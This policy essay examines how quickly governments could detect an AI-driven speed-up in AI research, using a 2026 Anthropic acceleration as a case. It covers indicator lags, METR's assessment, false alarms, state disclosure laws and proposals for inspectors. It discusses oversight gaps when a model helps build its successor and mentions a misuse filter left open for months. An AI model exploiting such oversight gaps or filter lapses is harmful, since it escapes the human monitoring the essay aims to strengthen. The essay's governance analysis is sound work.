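| Large data centre | 30 months | 9 months late | 16 months late | 19 months late |
| Chip factory | 54 months | 33 months late | 40 months late | 43 months late |

Even if an indicator detected an acceleration on its first day, the signal would be six months late for the data centre, and no measurement could come early enough for the chip factory either. A government has to decide on such projects using a forecast, or buy cheap options that shorten the lead time, such as a site that already has a grid connection.

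Late warning also matters more when progress is fast, because a government that learns this a year late may have no time left to secure its laboratories. If progress is slow, the same delay wastes money on the frontier but still leaves the government years to spread AI through its economy.

### When each indicator registered the change

The acceleration at Anthropic is the first real test of these indicators. The table counts months from October 2025.

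| Date | What became public | Months | What it supported at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | METR's revised task horizons | 3 | Faster growth since 2023, partly because the tasks had changed |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's first estimates of a steeper slope on its capability index, and the debate they started | 6 | A possible acceleration |
| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic's risk report | 10 | A significant speed-up, but below twofold |
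| September 2026 | The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| 5 November 2026 | METR's assessment | 13 | A speed-up of about 2 |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic's second amendment to its prospectus | 13 | The company's own twofold threshold met |

In spring 2026 the evidence was public, but careful people could read it either way. Todd thought it was too early to tell. The two explanations he found most plausible for Claude Mythos Preview were a fluke or some catching up by Anthropic, and an unusually large training run that the company could not keep repeating. He also doubted that AI was helping enough. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and Todd calculated that this would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times.

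Todd named five things to watch over the next three months, but they settled very little in that time. One was Mythos Preview's task horizon, which he expected to be about 40 hours at 50 per cent success. METR's measurement in May was too imprecise to confirm or rule out that figure. Another was a better estimate of how much AI helps researchers, but the first such estimate based on wide access to a company came in November.

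A third indicator was the price of computing, which has almost no publication delay because customers can see rental prices every day. The price of renting a chip had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but by Todd's account it had risen by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote, the first sharp increase. If AI workers become more valuable faster than companies can add chips, the price should keep rising. It had plenty of room to rise, since an Nvidia H100 then cost about $2 an hour and could run roughly ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. But a popular coding product, which Todd suggested as a possible cause of the increase, would raise demand for chips in a slow world too.

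By August, Anthropic knew more than it told the public. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company had built two models more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and that its staff were using the better one heavily. Anthropic was also less confident than before that progress had not yet doubled. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's risk report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests could no longer measure the newest models.

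The private report estimated the speed-up at just below two. The public learned roughly the same thing from METR 83 days later. In the 12-month policy example, a government with the private report would have had two months to decide, while one that waited for METR's report would have been a month late.

Regular company reports also have a built-in delay. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, and the August report covered models up to mid-July. If a change began just after one cut-off, the next cut-off was six months later, and writing and redaction took another month, the public would not read about the change for seven months.

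Most of the 13 months between the change and METR's publication passed before anyone outside Anthropic had started looking into it. METR's team began work at Anthropic on 12 August 2026, more than ten months after the change, and published twelve weeks later. A faster study could have saved a few weeks. Starting the same study in March might have saved five or six months, but with fewer models to compare.

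The 13 months may also overstate the delay. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, so the acceleration caused by AI, which is the part that matters for a fast world, may have begun later. If it began in April 2026, METR's assessment came only seven months afterward.

### A threshold that looks ahead

Within days of METR's report, Anthropic decided that it had met the twofold threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company announced this in an amendment to its prospectus on 10 November. Anthropic based the decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true,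 since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

A threshold that allows for expected progress can give earlier warning than one based only on measured progress, but outsiders find it much harder to check because the expectation depends on forecasts and unreleased models that only the company can see. The company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes since the previous report, so Anthropic revised its definition while the acceleration was already under way. A government that wants to use a company's threshold as its own trigger should keep a fixed copy of the definition.

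### Hindsight and false alarms

An official who acted on METR's January revision would have been right mostly by luck. The revision now looks like a good early warning because it came only three months after the change in October 2025, but very little of it was evidence of that change. Much of the apparent speed-up came from METR's change of tasks, and the new doubling time was within the old margin of error. The trend also began in 2023, so most of the models behind it predated October 2025.

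At the time, some people who took the faster trend seriously still did not expect it to last. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. In November, Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, had not expected a substantial acceleration. He had expected one, and he takes this as a sign that other forecasters made a mistake. That may be fair, but a government cannot tell in advance which commentator will be right.

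An indicator can also give a false alarm by detecting a real acceleration that has a different cause. Todd reports that Epoch AI thinks its capability index moved to a faster trend in early 2024, when many people were saying that the gains from larger training runs were running out. This acceleration happened well before AI did much of the research. A government that noticed it at once and switched to a frontier-first strategy, believing that AI was speeding up its own development, would have been mistaken about the cause.

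Watching more indicators more often makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a government follows six indicators, reads each one every three months, and treats as an alarm any reading that would occur by chance 5 per cent of the time. Over two years it takes 48 readings. If nothing has changed and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁸ = 91 per cent

If the government instead waits for the same indicator to give two alarms in a row, the chance of a false alarm over the two years falls to about 10 per cent. The second reading takes another three months, which is easily manageable for a government with nine months to decide but too long for one with two. Early but weak indicators are therefore more useful than they look, because they leave time to check their alarms.

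A false alarm also does little harm if the first response takes little effort. In January 2026, a sensible response to METR's revision would have been to ask Anthropic and its competitors for their internal figures. If the revision had been a false alarm, the government would have lost only some officials' time. Progress was in fact speeding up, and asking could have given the government better evidence by the summer.

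### The same delay hides more progress

The faster AI progresses, the more progress a delay of a given length leaves out of view. A report that is 13 months late leaves out 13 months of progress at the old pace, but at twice that pace it leaves out progress that used to take 26 months. If Anthropic reached four times its old pace, even a four-month gap between finishing a model and releasing it would leave out of view progress that used to take 16 months.

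Brinsa argues that the delay between an internal advance and its disclosure matters for oversight as well as communications, because when a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen during that delay. Someone who watches only product launches may still be judging one generation of models while the laboratory uses the next to develop a third.

### What the state laws require and omit

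Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose information. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks too, and to report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

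Illinois's SB 315 is similar and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, at least 27 months after the acceleration that METR found.

Incident reports are the wrong tool for detecting an acceleration. If a company's research doubled in speed and nothing went wrong, it would have no incident to report under either a 15-day or a 72-hour deadline. SB 53 comes closest to covering research automation. It also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But these summaries can omit the share of research that AI leads and the slope of the company's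 capability index.

Chan and colleagues find the same weakness in current reporting rules generally, which either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. CSET concluded from its workshop that public knowledge of research automation depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The Illinois audits might help if a developer's own framework covers research automation, as Anthropic's does. Auditors would have less to check if the framework were vaguer.

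### Proposals for faster reporting

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to send standard reports to officials and outside auditors. To help detect the start of an intelligence explosion, the reports would cover how much AI systems contribute to a company's research and how quickly its algorithms are becoming more efficient. They would also describe how the company decides to expand its internal use of AI research systems, where those systems affect high-stakes decisions, and what incidents they have caused.

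Suppose such a law had been in force in October 2025, with quarterly reports that each took a month to prepare. A doubling of pace might take about six months to distinguish from errors in individual scores. Officials would then have seen it seven to ten months after the change, depending on when the quarter ended. For the 12-month policy, that leaves two to five months to decide. Reporting cannot remove the initial six-month delay, because detecting a change in pace requires scores from several models.

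A stronger version would put inspectors inside the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest embedded auditors or supervisors, citing the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the federal office that supervises national banks. They also raise the possibility of testing AI systems before a company uses them internally. An on-site inspector would not have to wait for a quarterly report and could ask why a team had stopped checking its agents' work.

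Better staff surveys would be cheap. METR wanted Anthropic to survey more of its staff and frame the questions differently. Redwood Research would rather survey employees who have thought hard about how much AI helps them, even if they are unrepresentative, and then correct for low-value work they would not have done without AI. Both surveys would be worth running, because a large gap between their results would show how much the answer depends on whom the company asks.

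A new law would also take time to produce data. If a state started now and moved as slowly as New York did after its legislature voted, the first reports would arrive in mid-2028 or later. Mowshowitz backs a quicker option, the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see METR's full report within months. But the report would cover only one company at one time, so they would need to repeat the process to follow a trend.

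### Cost, secrecy and abuse

Measurement would take little labor by the standards of the industry. METR's study at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks, so four such studies a year at each of five laboratories would take about 550, the work of about a dozen full-time evaluators. The companies' own staff would also have to gather data and answer questions, which may be the larger burden. A revenue threshold like New York's would at least exempt small developers.

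Trade secrecy, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence, is a more serious objection. If publication helped competitors catch up, it could speed up the progress that a government wants time to prepare for, and would weaken the lead that a frontier-first strategy depends on. Reporting confidentially to a government avoids most of this but creates a new target for spies. An agency that holds every laboratory's research data would need security about as good as the laboratories' own.

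A compromise would be to publish only the few numbers that reveal little about how a company trains its models, such as the slope of a capability index with its margin of error. Details of training methods or of how the company divides its computing power reveal much more, so those could go only to inspectors. The public would still have to trust the inspectors on the hardest question, which is how much of a change in slope AI has caused.

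These powers could also do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that poorly designed rules for controlling AI research could let a government slow down every company except one it favours. Reporting rules are less dangerous than a power to halt research, but officials could still leak a rival's data to a national champion. The law would also need to define AI-driven self-improvement, a question that Lorica notes METR's findings highlight. If companies chose their own definitions, their reports would be hard to compare.

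Companies also can't report problems they haven't noticed. The August risk report disclosed that one of Anthropic's automatic misuse filters had a gap for eleven months before the company found it. A law with a 72-hour reporting deadline would have made no difference during those months.

Governments can also gain time by putting policy in place faster, and a month saved this way helps as much as a month's earlier warning. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They suggest emergency plans, war games and the careful use of AI in policymaking. If officials had already drafted the 12-month policy, found the staff and settled who was in charge, it might take only six months to put in place. They would then have had five months to decide after METR's assessment, which came 13 months after the change.
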